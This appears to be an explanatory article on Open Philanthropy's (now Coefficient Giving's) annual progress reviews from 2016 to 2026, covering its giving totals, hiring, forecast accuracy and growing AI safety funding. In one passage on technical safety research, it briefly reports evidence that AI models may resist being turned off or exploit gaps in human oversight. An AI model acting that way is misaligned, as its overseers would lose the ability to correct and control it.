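# Open Philanthropy's annual "Our Progress and Plans" reviews

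## What are Open Philanthropy's annual reviews, and how have they changed?

Open Philanthropy is an American grantmaking organization that has been called Coefficient Giving since November 2025. Its staff study problems such as malaria, factory farming, pandemics and the risks of advanced AI, and they advise donors on which projects to fund. Most of the money comes from one foundation, Good Ventures. Every spring since 2016, the organization's leaders have published a review of the past year and their plans for the next one, making eleven reviews so far. The early reviews list goals from the previous year's post with the result under each, while the recent ones are closer to essays.

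### From GiveWell Labs to Coefficient Giving

In 2011 Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, were setting up Good Ventures and seeking advice on how to give away their fortune. People often told Tuna to follow her passions. She told the Associated Press, in an interview that The Chronicle of Philanthropy drew on, that if every major donor did so, philanthropy would miss some of its biggest opportunities. She and Moskovitz met GiveWell, a nonprofit that researches which charities do the most good. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, that meeting led to GiveWell Labs, a joint effort to work out what someone with millions or billions of dollars should fund. Its co-founders included Holden Karnofsky and Alexander Berger, who between them would write all eleven reviews.

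GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project in August 2014, as Karnofsky (2014) announced in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)*. In the first review, *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, Karnofsky hoped to finish separating the project from GiveWell by the end of 2016. A year later he reported that the work had been "more time-consuming than anticipated" and moved the date to mid-2017. The new legal arrangement took effect on June 1, 2017, according to Karnofsky (2017) in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*. GiveWell sold assets and transferred staff to a new limited liability company, and the two organizations have had separate boards and finances since. According to the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money or time), the organization dropped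 "Project" from its name around December 2019.

The organization last changed its name on November 18, 2025, from Open Philanthropy to Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) gives the main reason. For most of its history the organization had worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures", and many outsiders thought the two were the same. By then other donors had become more important, supplying about 15% of the money the organization raised or directed in 2024. The old name had also stood for an unusual degree of openness. In the early years staff published notes from nearly every conversation with experts and wrote candidly about the possible downsides of new hires, but that kind of transparency "didn't scale well", according to the same post.

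### Why the organization "recommends" grants

The reviews refer throughout to "recommended" grants because Open Philanthropy advises on other people's money. Karnofsky defined a recommended grant in *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* as one that a staff member has proposed and that he and Tuna have approved. Such a grant generally still depends on a signed agreement and checks of the recipient, so a yearly total of recommended grants can include money that no grantee has yet received.

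In the very early days, approval took the form of an email to Tuna. Staff later gained a good deal of autonomy, though Tuna and Moskovitz have been more closely involved again since 2023. The couple have always had the final say. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Berger (2024) wrote, "We're not a foundation", and added that the staff do not ultimately control the couple's money.

According to *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger 2025), Good Ventures did not employ these people itself because Open Philanthropy had always meant to work for many donors. For most of the period the reviews cover, this was mostly an ambition, and Karnofsky listed outreach to other donors as a low priority year after year.

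### How it chooses causes

Staff choose a field first and look for grants within it second. They judge a field on three criteria, which Coefficient Giving (2025), in *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving*, defines as follows:

- **Importance:** how many individuals the problem affects, and how deeply.
- **Neglectedness:** how much philanthropic money the problem already attracts. The less there is, the further an extra dollar should go.
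- **Tractability:** how much philanthropic money can add to progress.

Lead poisoning shows how the criteria combine. It causes around a million deaths a year, roughly as many as malaria or tuberculosis. Before 2024 it received only $10–15 million a year in philanthropic funding, less than 1% of what went to either of those diseases. There was also evidence that action works. After Bangladesh's food safety authority acted on lead in turmeric, a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30%.

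Within a field, staff look for the most good per dollar, but this is harder to measure in some fields than in others. For health and economic growth, they convert different outcomes into comparable terms. Nobody can observe a small drop in the chance of an engineered pandemic, so for work on that risk they rely more on intermediate goals and on ranking grants against one another.

That difference roughly matches the split between the organization's two portfolios. In *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, Karnofsky still called them "near-termist" and "long-termist". A year later, in *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021*, he wrote that staff wanted to replace the first term because near-termist work was defined by verifiable results and a reliance on evidence, and not just by a view about timelines. The new names appear in the May 2022 review. Global Health and Wellbeing (GHW) covers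 health, development, farm animal welfare, science and some policy work. "Longtermism" covered AI risk, biosecurity and building those fields. The organization renamed it Global Catastrophic Risks (GCR) in 2023, on the grounds that these dangers are not only long-term. Through 2022, about 70% of all funding had gone to GHW and 30% to the portfolio that became GCR.

### The eleven reviews

The annual review series began in April 2016. Coefficient Giving also lists three progress reports from 2014 and 2015 under "Annual Reviews", but those first appeared on GiveWell's blog, when Open Philanthropy was still part of GiveWell.

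| Published | Year under review | Author | Treatment of last year's plans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 29, 2016 | 2015 | Karnofsky | Summary of goals from four posts, with quotations in footnotes |
| March 14, 2017 | 2016 | Karnofsky | Quotations in their original order, each with a result |
| March 20, 2018 | 2017 | Karnofsky | The same |
| April 8, 2019 | 2018 | Karnofsky | The same |
| May 1, 2020 | 2019 | Karnofsky | Quotations with results, no promise to keep the order |
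| April 23, 2021 | 2020 | Karnofsky | The same |
| May 12, 2022 | 2021 | Karnofsky and Berger | Two quotations |
| May 10, 2023 | 2022 | Berger | Four quotations |
| March 27, 2024 | 2023 | Berger | None; an essay with "lessons learned" |
| March 6, 2025 | 2024 | Berger | None; program updates and three themes |
| March 12, 2026 | 2025 | Berger | None; a personal letter |

### Goal, then result: 2016 to 2023

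Open Philanthropy's practice of publicly checking its plans came from its parent organization, GiveWell. In the same month as the first Open Philanthropy review, GiveWell (2016) published a comparison of its own charity research with the plans it had made in early 2015. A September 2015 update on Open Philanthropy, published on GiveWell's blog, had already quoted goals set six months before and reported on each. It also acknowledged that staff had spent so long investigating a single grant of about $1.2 million for AI safety research that their search for a biosecurity specialist had suffered.

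Starting in March 2017, Karnofsky used a fixed format to compare the previous year's plans with their outcomes. He went through the plans in order, quoting each one after the words "Last year, we wrote" and reporting the outcome below it. For example, under the 2016 biosecurity plan, "We hope to recommend at least $10 million worth of grants", he reported a little over $21 million, more than double the target. The excess was due to one recipient, the Center for Health Security, which accounted for $16 million.

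Readers can check dollars, hires, publications and deadlines in this way, but not whether the money did any good. In the same passage, Karnofsky wrote that he could not yet point to any tangible impact. In *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, he made it a major priority to build an "impact evaluation" function, which would give a partly independent assessment of what the grants had achieved. The following May, he reported one major case study, for internal use only, and hoped to be ready to start hiring for the team within a year. In April 2021, he wrote that staff had "temporarily deprioritized" the work in favor of a search for new causes.

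The format did expose a goal that staff had dropped, which is a point in its favor. But when a goal is left out of one year's plan, the next review's comparison omits it too. Impact evaluation was not among the goals for 2021, and the May 2022 review doesn't mention it. The reviews also quote earlier goals selectively. By May 2022, in *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*, Karnofsky and Berger quoted only two passages from the year before, leaving out, for example, the goal of publishing a model of how quickly to spend money on near-termist causes. Readers who want to be sure that nothing is missing have to check the previous year's post themselves.

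### The change of chief executive

Karnofsky wrote the first six reviews alone. In June 2021, Berger became co-CEO and took charge of Global Health and Wellbeing grants, while Karnofsky kept the Longtermism side. They signed the next review together. On March 8, 2023, Karnofsky went on leave to explore working directly on AI safety, starting with standards that might keep companies from deploying dangerous systems. Berger quoted Karnofsky's announcement in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, which said that the two of them, along with Tuna and Moskovitz, had been discussing since 2018 how the organization could run without Karnofsky.

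Berger ran the organization alone during the leave, and in July 2023 he formally took over as sole CEO. Karnofsky stayed on, and an Open Philanthropy newsletter that autumn gave his new title as Director of AI Strategy. He left in April 2024, within weeks of the first review in the new style.

Berger kept the old format for his first solo review in May 2023, and quoted more of the previous year's plans than the joint review had. So the format did not end as soon as its inventor stopped writing the reviews.

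### Essay, themes, letter: 2024 to 2026

The reviews changed in March 2024, when Berger wrote at greater length than in the previous two years. His only explanation was that he had more to share. Most of the extra length covered why the organization had changed its priorities and where he thought it had gone wrong.

This kind of writing can reveal failures that the ledger could not. Staff had seen lead exposure as a possible cause to work on since 2019, and a report they commissioned came out in 2021, but they took another two and a half years to start work in earnest. Berger went through the successive decisions to wait, which had each looked reasonable on their own but together made for "a painfully long delay". No earlier review had set a goal on lead, so a line-by-line comparison would have missed the delay.

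The drawback was that the reviews no longer listed last year's plans alongside this year's results. In May 2023, Berger expected to hire more than 20 people over the following year. The 2024 essay gives a headcount of about 110 and mentions that the team had more than doubled in two years, but readers can't work out from those figures how many people joined in one year.

Berger's March 2025 review kept the short updates on each program and arranged the rest around three themes: a new leadership team, work with other donors, and progress in AI. It also reported progress on some of the 2024 plans. Staff had promised a fund that several donors would share, and the Lead Exposure Action Fund had raised $104 million. They had meant to pick one new program in the GHW portfolio, and were about to name someone to lead work on economic growth in poorer countries. The review did not cover the process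 Berger had proposed for programs to bid for extra money, or how the organization should relate to the effective altruism movement, which he had wanted to think about.

Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) departs most from the earlier format. Berger called it "a more personal reflection" and left out the program-by-program updates. He wrote that in 2025 staff had "set out to lay the groundwork for giving at a greater scale", and that "we crushed it". The March 2025 review had set more specific priorities: permanent heads for every team, new written strategies, and more staff for partnerships and communications. The letter reports that the partnerships team grew from two people to ten and that the communications team doubled from its size at the end of 2024. It does not report on the organization-wide strategy, which Berger had named as a priority for himself.

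The goals for 2026 will be even harder to check, because they contain almost no numbers apart from a plan to hire about 70 people. The funding goal is only to "significantly scale our funding again".

Readers also now have a harder time checking the reviews independently. In 2025 Berger warned that the public grants database gave an "increasingly inaccurate picture" because it generally left out money from donors other than Good Ventures. Since the name change, each program has been a fund that outside donors can join, with its own page of featured grants instead of a shared database. The new site has no central list of grants that readers could use to check the letter's headline figure of more than $1 billion directed in 2025.

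## How closely did results match the plans?

Open Philanthropy usually gave away at least as much money as it had planned. Its plans to study its own work slipped more often, and in 2021 Karnofsky shelved the main project for checking what the grants had achieved.

### Planned and reported giving

The table compares each year's plan with the total Open Philanthropy later reported. Most totals are minimums, such as "over $200 million", so comparisons between years are rough.

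| Year | Plan | Reported total | What the total covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | No overall figure | Under $20 million | Leaves out GiveWell's charities |
| 2016 | At least $10 million in each of three causes | Over $100 million | Leaves out $50 million for GiveWell's charities |
| 2017 | At least $100 million | Well over $100 million | Leaves out about $90 million for GiveWell's charities |
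| 2018 | Well over $100 million | Well over $100 million | Leaves out about $70 million for GiveWell's charities |
| 2019 | Well over $100 million, without GiveWell's charities | Over $200 million | Includes GiveWell's charities from this year on |
| 2020 | Over $200 million | Over $200 million | As in 2019 |
| 2021 | Over $200 million | Over $400 million | As in 2019 |
| 2022 | About $800 million (double 2021) | Over $650 million | As in 2019 |
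| 2023 | Over $700 million | Over $750 million | As in 2019 |
| 2024 | None | None; roughly $670 million by inference | Includes over $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures |
| 2025 | About $1.2 billion (triple 2021), dropped in 2023 | Over $1 billion | Includes over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures |

With the GiveWell money added back, the 2018 total was at least $170 million, so giving did not double in 2019, although the table might suggest it did. Which year a grant belongs to is also not always clear. Karnofsky called a five-year grant to launch Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology the largest recommendation of 2019, but he had already counted it in the review for 2018.

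The targets for 2018 to 2021 were easy to meet. Karnofsky wrote in *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* that it could be several years before Open Philanthropy tried to give much more, so each plan set a minimum near the current level of giving. His forecast for 2017 was more demanding. He guessed that AI risk, biosecurity, criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare would together receive $70–90 million, and they received about $95 million. Without a single $30 million grant to the AI company OpenAI, the total would have fallen below his range.

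Karnofsky's least accurate guess was for a small amount. He expected Berger's other work on U.S. policy to produce about $10 million in grants in 2016, but it produced $3–4 million, plus one renewal of unstated size, because Berger spent much of that time on other things.

In 2021, giving was about twice the minimum Karnofsky had set. Support for GiveWell's recommendations rose from $100 million to $300 million that year, which would account for the whole increase in giving if the total includes all of it. Some of the $300 million reached charities after 2021. Berger reported a $48.8 million grant for water chlorination in Malawi among the 2022 grants, but the money came from the 2021 allocation.

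### The plan to double and then triple

In May 2022, Karnofsky and Berger made the boldest forecast in the series, aiming to roughly double 2021's giving in 2022, to about $800 million, and triple it by 2025, to about $1.2 billion. The stock market fell within months and upset the plan, and Open Philanthropy gave just over $650 million in 2022. Berger reported that it had cut its tentative allocation to GiveWell's recommended charities from $500 million to $350 million. That cut accounts for about the whole shortfall, so the rest of the giving was roughly on plan.

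In the same review, Berger dropped the goal for 2025. He expected Open Philanthropy to recommend over $700 million in 2023, and it recommended over $750 million.

The March 2025 review doesn't give a total for 2024, but there are two ways to estimate one. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, which Berger described as a rise of more than 50%. This implies a 2024 total of around $670 million. According to the organization's press release about its new name, donors other than Good Ventures supplied more than $100 million in 2024. Berger had put their share at about 15%, which also implies a total of around $670 million. Wikipedia's *Coefficient Giving* has a similar figure, "over $650 million".

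If these estimates are right, giving fell by about $80 million between 2023 and 2024, and neither of the next two reviews mentions it. The size of the fall is uncertain, partly because the 15% share refers to money "raised or directed", and some of what donors pledged in 2024 may not have gone out as grants that year.

Without money from other donors, the 2025 total is around $800 million, about twice the 2021 figure but short of the abandoned target of $1.2 billion. Other donors added more than $200 million, which brings the result close to the target, but they supplied very little when Karnofsky and Berger set that target.

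### Hiring

Before 2022, the reviews included no hiring target for the whole staff. Hiring was a major priority in 2018, when a year-long search for research analysts led to five hires. Karnofsky reported that the search, especially the extended trials for candidates, had been harder than staff had hoped, and that they would not run such a large trial program again in 2019. By May 2020, Open Philanthropy had just over 40 people.

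Growth then sped up. In May 2022, Karnofsky and Berger reported 27 full-time hires since the previous update. They planned more than 30 in 2022 and over 100 within four years. A year later, Berger reported 38 hires, which was above the target, but he counted from May to May, while the plan covered the calendar year.

No review revisits the four-year target, but Open Philanthropy had probably met it by about the end of 2024. In March 2024, Berger said there were about 110 staff, more than double the number two years earlier, so there must have been fewer than 55 in early 2022. By the end of 2024 there were nearly 150, a net gain of more than 90. Total hires must have been higher, because some people left.

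### Two projects announced in 2019

In April 2019, Karnofsky named two research projects as major priorities for the year. The first, "worldview investigations," would examine debatable beliefs that shaped how Open Philanthropy chose its causes, such as the belief that transformative AI had a real chance of arriving by 2036. Staff would set out the arguments on both sides so that outsiders could criticize them. The second was impact evaluation, the partly independent check on past grants.

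Karnofsky set similar goals for the worldview and impact evaluation work. By 2020 he wanted thorough write-ups of at least one or two key beliefs, a much better understanding of the impact of at least one or two sets of grants, and a plan for expanding each team. Nick Beckstead led the worldview work with several others, and it was a major priority for the newly hired analysts. Karnofsky named only Morgan Davis, who had been running operations on an interim basis, for impact evaluation.

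The worldview work ran late, and three reports were still in draft in May 2020, when Karnofsky wrote that the work had been "significantly more challenging than expected". The questions spanned many fields, so analysts had to learn several large literatures in which they would never be true experts. The team narrowed its focus to whether there was a strong case that transformative AI could plausibly arrive within a couple of decades.

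By April 2021 the team had published them, as Karnofsky reported:

- Joseph Carlsmith estimated how much computing power it takes to match the human brain.
- Ajeya Cotra forecast when transformative AI might arrive, in a report still labeled a draft.
- Tom Davidson estimated the chance of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can) using "semi-informative priors", which rely on very general evidence such as how long researchers have been trying.

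Karnofsky promised at least two more reports on transformative AI in 2021, and the next review listed two. Davidson's report was about whether AI could greatly speed up economic growth, and Carlsmith's was about the danger of AI systems that seek power. All three left in 2025. Coefficient Giving now lists rebuilding an AI research team as a possible priority for 2026.

Impact evaluation produced much less. Besides the one major case study, staff had several shorter ones in progress by May 2020, but they had no reliable, repeatable method. Karnofsky put the work on hold the following spring, citing personnel changes and the search for new causes, and said he intended to resume it.

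### The internal portfolio reviews

Impact evaluation was partly a response to an earlier kind of self-assessment. In 2017 staff began writing "portfolio reviews", internal documents about the impact of a large set of grants, the lessons learned and what to expect next. They finished reviews of farm animal welfare and AI risk that year, slightly ahead of plan. Karnofsky wrote that they might publish summaries later, and planned reviews of every major focus area for 2018.

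In April 2019, Karnofsky reported that the criminal justice and farm animal teams had written reviews of their own work. Open Philanthropy had still not published any summaries, though he again left that possibility open. None of the later annual reviews mentions a public summary of any portfolio review, including the 2017 portfolio review on AI risk.

Staff published research on some of the assumptions behind their grants. David Roodman studied whether reducing imprisonment increases crime and concluded that the net effect is probably zero at typical margins in the United States. Cotra examined whether hens are better off in cage-free systems, where they can behave more naturally but may die at higher rates during the transition. She favored cage-free systems on balance. These studies help assess whether the grants had sensible aims, but they don't measure what the grants achieved.

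### How accurate are staff forecasts?

When staff recommend a grant, they can add predictions to their write-up, such as a 70% chance that the grantee will reach a certain milestone within a year. The grant's investigator usually marks each prediction true or false when the grant comes up for renewal. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) is an internal analysis of these predictions. By March 2022 staff had made 2,850 predictions, of which 1,345 had come due. Of those, staff had marked 743 as true or false and 115 as "not assessed", and the other 487 were overdue for scoring.

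Prieto first checked calibration, or whether things that staff call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Staff did fairly well except when they were most confident. Events they rated more than 90% likely happened only slightly more than half the time, but this is based on just eight scored predictions. In replies to readers, Prieto ran further tests on the whole record and found weak evidence of general overconfidence.

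He also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% would give an average of 0.25. Staff averaged 0.217, close to the 0.21 of untrained first-year participants in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting study.

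Staff did only modestly better than chance mainly because their forecasts had low "resolution", meaning they did not give much higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that didn't. Their resolution was 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 0.25, where higher is better. Perfect calibration with that resolution would have given a Brier score of about 0.213, so poor calibration worsened their score by only about 0.004. Prieto noted that staff made most forecasts in seconds or minutes, and was unsure whether spending longer would be worth the effort.

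Longer-range forecasts were no less accurate than shorter-range ones, possibly because staff attempted them only on easier questions. Many of the predictions concern a grantee's progress, such as whether it will hire staff on time. Some depend on Open Philanthropy's own choices, such as one giving an 80% chance that "we will want to renew" a grant. A good score on such questions shows that staff understand their grantees, whether or not the grants helped anyone.

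### Grading its own work

Open Philanthropy's staff produced almost all of the evidence above, and they have an interest in the organization looking successful. Prieto raised this problem about the forecasts. People who score their own predictions may unknowingly choose events that are easy to predict, or give themselves the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases. The overdue predictions may also differ from the ones staff had scored.

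The annual reviews leave similar room for generous grading. For instance, Karnofsky hoped to choose focus areas within scientific research by early 2018. Staff instead published an update on their approach to neglected research goals, and he counted the original aim as "largely achieved (in spirit)".

Claims about impact leave more room for bias than dollar totals and hiring numbers do. In March 2017, Karnofsky named an Illinois law as the most significant result so far of the criminal justice grants. The estimate that it would reduce the state's prison population by about 3,000 came from the Alliance for Safety and Justice, the grantee that had campaigned for it. A year later, he cited a better source for what appears to be the same law, a state advisory council that projected a reduction of 4,000 by 2025. The council's figure measures the law's effect but not how much the grant helped get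 it passed.

Berger acknowledged in the 2026 letter that for years he had "struggled to crisply articulate our track record". He wrote that Coefficient Giving's grants had saved over 100,000 lives and improved the lives of over 3 billion farm animals, but he did not show in the letter how staff arrived at either number.

Karnofsky's reason for keeping the impact case studies private was that they often drew on "frank conversations with grantees" and other people in the field. This is a reasonable concern, since grantees might be less honest with a major funder if they expected their words to be published. But it doesn't rule out a short public summary, which Karnofsky had considered for the portfolio reviews, or a confidential check by someone outside the organization.

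Open Philanthropy arranged an outside check at least once. In 2022, staff estimated that their housing reform grants had done far more good per dollar than the cost-effectiveness bar required. Karnofsky and Berger reported commissioning an outside review of this analysis before deciding whether to hire someone to lead a larger program. Housing reform was still one of the organization's programs in March 2024, but the later annual reviews don't report what the reviewers found.

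## What do the reviews report about AI grants and the staff to make them?

Open Philanthropy's AI grants grew from about $11 million in 2016 to more than $350 million in 2025. For much of that time, Open Philanthropy had too few people to find and assess grants, and Berger has since admitted that it was too slow to fund technical AI safety. Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026.

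The reviews give a total for AI grants in only two years, 2016 and 2017. Most of the later figures below come from Coefficient Giving's September 2026 post, *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, and the rest from the 2026 letter.

| Year | Technical AI safety alone | Wider total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | Not given | About $11 million |
| 2017 | Not given | About $40 million |
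| 2018–2023 | Not given | Not given |
| 2024 | $46 million | $168 million |
| 2025 | $157 million | $351 million |
| 2026 | Not given | Over $1 billion expected |

The wider totals for 2016 and 2017 cover all grants on AI risk. The totals from 2024 onward cover technical safety, security and field-building, and may leave out some policy grants.

### The first grants

In the first annual review, Karnofsky made AI risk a "major priority" for 2016. He thought the cause was unusually strong on importance, neglectedness and tractability, but that one specialist could not handle it alone. Daniel Dewey would work on it full-time, and Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead would give it a lot of time. Karnofsky expected other work, such as choosing causes and refining cost-effectiveness estimates, to suffer.

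A year later, Karnofsky wrote that the AI work hadn't required cutting or suspending any other top priority. But staff had spent less time than planned on cost-effectiveness estimates, forecasting and the history of philanthropy, so the AI work may have displaced some other work, as he had predicted.

About half of the 2016 money, $5.56 million, went to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. The Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms received $2.4 million, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute about $2 million, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, $500,000. Karnofsky wanted to create more places in universities for technical safety research and to support existing organizations that could use money right away.

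AI grants rose to about $40 million in 2017, but $30 million of that was a single grant to OpenAI. The remaining $10 million or so was close to the 2016 total. Karnofsky reported that $6.5 million of it paid for technical safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Berkeley AI Research and Percy Liang's lab at Stanford.

### The terms of the OpenAI grant

OpenAI was a young nonprofit lab when it approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a partnership. According to Open Philanthropy's public page on the grant (2017), OpenAI would receive $10 million a year for three years in general support, which it could spend on any of its work. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this role rather than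 from the money.

Open Philanthropy also disclosed several personal ties. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisors to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Disclosing these ties didn't remove the conflict of interest. Grants at the time needed approval from Karnofsky and Tuna, and critics have pointed out that the public account of the decision contains no sign that Karnofsky recused himself.

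Open Philanthropy has also required staff who investigate grants to disclose relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and financial interests that might overlap with their grants, and to update these disclosures at least once a year.

The annual reviews contain little about the partnership with OpenAI. Karnofsky gave the amount of the grant in the review for 2017 but didn't mention the board seat, and none of the later reviews assesses whether the arrangement made OpenAI safer. This is a serious omission, because the grant made up about three-quarters of that year's AI giving and the case for it rested on influence over OpenAI. Dario and Daniela Amodei later left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic, one of its main rivals, and Moskovitz was among Anthropic's early investors. So the people behind Open Philanthropy kept close ties to leading AI companies.

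### From Georgetown to Redwood Research

The next very large AI grant, for policy research, paid for the launch of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Karnofsky did not give the amount in the reviews for 2018 or 2019.

The reviews for the following years list AI grantees but give almost no figures. In 2019, staff renewed their support for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and for Ought, a nonprofit research lab, and welcomed a second class of Open Philanthropy AI Fellows. In 2020, according to Karnofsky, they funded several projects on adversarial robustness, or making AI systems harder to fool with deliberately misleading inputs. Karnofsky and Berger listed the Centre for the Governance of AI and a Massachusetts Institute of Technology project on trends in AI and computing among the 2021 grantees.

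Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on aligning AI with human interests, also received major support in 2021. Good Ventures lists two early grants to Redwood, totaling $8.79 million. Open Philanthropy followed these with $10.7 million over 18 months, or about $7 million a year. In 2026, Coefficient Giving recommended more than $70 million over two years, about five times as much per year.

In 2023, staff published two requests for proposals in response to the wave of new language models. One was for benchmarks that test how well these models carry out tasks on their own, as agents. The other was for research on how the models would affect the world. Berger later reported that the technical safety team had spent about $25 million on agent benchmarks in 2024, which would be about half of that year's technical safety giving. The American and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were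 using some of the benchmarks to check whether AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or create pandemics. This is some of the clearest evidence in the reviews that people outside AI safety were using work the AI grants had funded, although better tests do not by themselves make models safer.

### Why staffing fell behind

In March 2024, Berger admitted that Open Philanthropy had hired too slowly for its work on global catastrophic risks. He reported that grants in this area rose more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the number of program staff only doubled. Each person was therefore responsible, on average, for more than three times as much money. As concern about AI grew, the team was too small to pursue all the opportunities this created.

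Berger thought the organization's "careful and intense" hiring process had served it well in many ways but had been too slow here. Experienced candidates were also scarce, because few other funders had supported the field. Until January 2024, three of the four most senior program leaders had been at the organization for at least eight years, and the fourth for five. That was a credit to Karnofsky's early recruiting, but it suggested to Berger that the organization had given other people too few chances to lead.

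Berger also blamed himself for nearly overlooking Howie Lempel, an early employee who returned after seven years away as interim head of the GCR portfolio. He only learned that Lempel might be available because his colleague Luke Muehlhauser told him.

Slow hiring had partly been a deliberate choice, which Berger didn't mention. In May 2020, Karnofsky listed hiring among the "relatively low priorities" for the coming year because he planned to hold giving at about its current level. He also called the research on AI timelines "a very hard area to hire for". The plan to hire more than 30 people came only in 2022, at the end of the period when GCR grants outgrew the staff.

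The remedy was to recruit more people at every level. A hiring round begun in fall 2023 was almost finished, and Berger expected it to bring in 10 to 15 people. He worried that most new recruits would be fairly junior, so he planned to look for senior candidates and prepare existing staff for bigger roles. Lempel was going to write a strategy for the team's growth.

A year later, Lempel was no longer on the leadership team, and the March 2025 review doesn't mention his strategy. Emily Oehlsen, who had led the health portfolio, was taking over the AI work. Open Philanthropy had failed to recruit a senior outsider with extensive technical safety experience, so Peter Favaloro took over the technical safety grants in late 2024. He had joined years earlier to work on how much to give to near-termist causes.

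### The dispute over influence in Washington

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies, through the nonprofit Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics worried that the fellows would draw lawmakers' attention to speculative catastrophes and away from harms that AI was already causing. They also pointed to Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, which might benefit from strict rules that smaller competitors would struggle to meet.

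Berger responded to this kind of criticism in March 2024, without naming the article. He called the media's curiosity and skepticism understandable and welcomed hard questions, including about Open Philanthropy. He wanted more funders to enter the field and wrote that his staff were helping them do so. He also argued that the grantees "disagree profoundly amongst themselves" about how likely catastrophes are and what to do about them. As an example, he cited one paper that found language models could help people with little training develop pathogens, and another, from the research organization RAND, that found current models did not increase the risk.

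The RAND example shows that grantees were free to publish results that weakened the case for alarm. But the critics mainly worried that a single funder had so much say over who advised the government, and a range of opinion among the people it chose doesn't resolve that concern. In the same review, Berger counted this influence as a success. He wrote that grantees had contributed to the American executive order on AI and to Britain's AI Safety Summit, and that policymakers would have been slower to act without the organization's efforts.

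More donors have joined since then, but those who give through Coefficient Giving still rely on its staff's recommendations, so the influence may be no less concentrated. Donors who give on their own, using other advisors, would do more to address the critics' concern.

Politics then turned against AI safety, which Berger had not expected. In 2024 the governor of California vetoed a bill that would have protected whistleblowers at AI companies and required developers to assess risks before releasing models. U.S. Senate hearings led to no meaningful legislation, and a well-organized lobby formed to oppose safety rules. France, which hosted the next international summit in early 2025, renamed it the AI Action Summit and gave safety a minor role.

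Berger admitted in March 2025 that he "didn't predict this degree of countermobilization". Some of the opposition seemed easy to explain, because companies had more money at stake and AI had not yet caused large public harms. But he wondered whether safety advocates had also gone too far in avoidable ways. He thought, for instance, that the first version of the California bill had turned some thoughtful and influential people against regulation, and that opposition from supporters of open-source AI had been damaging. The review does not show how much difference a more cautious campaign would have made.

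### A slow start on technical safety

While policy work was going badly, technical research was becoming more useful. Researchers had long predicted that advanced AI might resist being turned off or exploit gaps in human oversight. By 2024, models were capable enough for researchers to test for this directly, and they had found suggestive evidence of both. Open Philanthropy committed about $50 million to technical safety that year. Berger called this pace "too slow" and wrote that "we're now playing catchup".

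Hiring was one reason, and Open Philanthropy's disappointment with the results of its earlier technical grants was the other. Berger thought the staff had been slow to see that more capable AI might make new grants worth more. He may be right, but the reviews don't identify which grants had disappointed or why. There is no public summary of the 2017 portfolio review on AI risk, so outsiders can't tell whether the early results were poor enough to justify caution.

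Ajeya Cotra ran the technical grants until 2024, when she decided to focus on tracking AI capabilities and planning for the possibility that transformative AI would arrive within a few years. Both were reasonable uses of her time, but the technical program changed leaders just as it needed to expand.

Information security had a similar problem. This work includes preventing the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without its maker's permission. Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy had recognized early that information security was important, but nobody had clearly been in charge of it in recent years. He thought the organization had probably been too slow to hire dedicated staff. It had since made several grants and planned to put more effort into the area.

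### The expansion of 2025 and 2026

Open Philanthropy's main response was a request for proposals for technical safety research, through which it planned to award at least $40 million within a few months. In early 2025, staff concluded that the field had enough promising research directions and now mainly lacked money and talent. They changed how they approved grants to get through the applications faster. Technical safety giving rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread across more than 200 grants that averaged under $800,000.

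Berger reported this growth in Coefficient Giving's 2026 letter but warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year. His staff could spend their time expanding existing grantees or helping to create new organizations. New organizations take far more work per dollar at first, but can absorb much more money later. If short-term and long-term growth conflicted, he preferred long-term growth.

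Staff were also hard to find and keep. After Cotra, Davidson and Carlsmith left, Berger saw it as a good sign that outside groups such as METR, which tests AI models, could now host research like theirs. But he still needed people who could turn that research into funding plans. Some candidates he wanted to hire thought they could do as much good on AI companies' safety teams, where they might earn millions of dollars a year. Coefficient Giving would not match those salaries but was considering changes to make its pay more competitive.

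By September 2026, the warning about slow growth was out of date. Coefficient Giving reported that it had committed $352 million to AI safety, security and field-building in August, slightly more than in all of 2025. If its AI grants pass $1 billion for the year, they will roughly match what it gave to all causes in 2025. Staff sped up partly because many experts now expect transformative AI sooner than before, and partly because new organizations need time to hire and plan before a possible large increase in donations.

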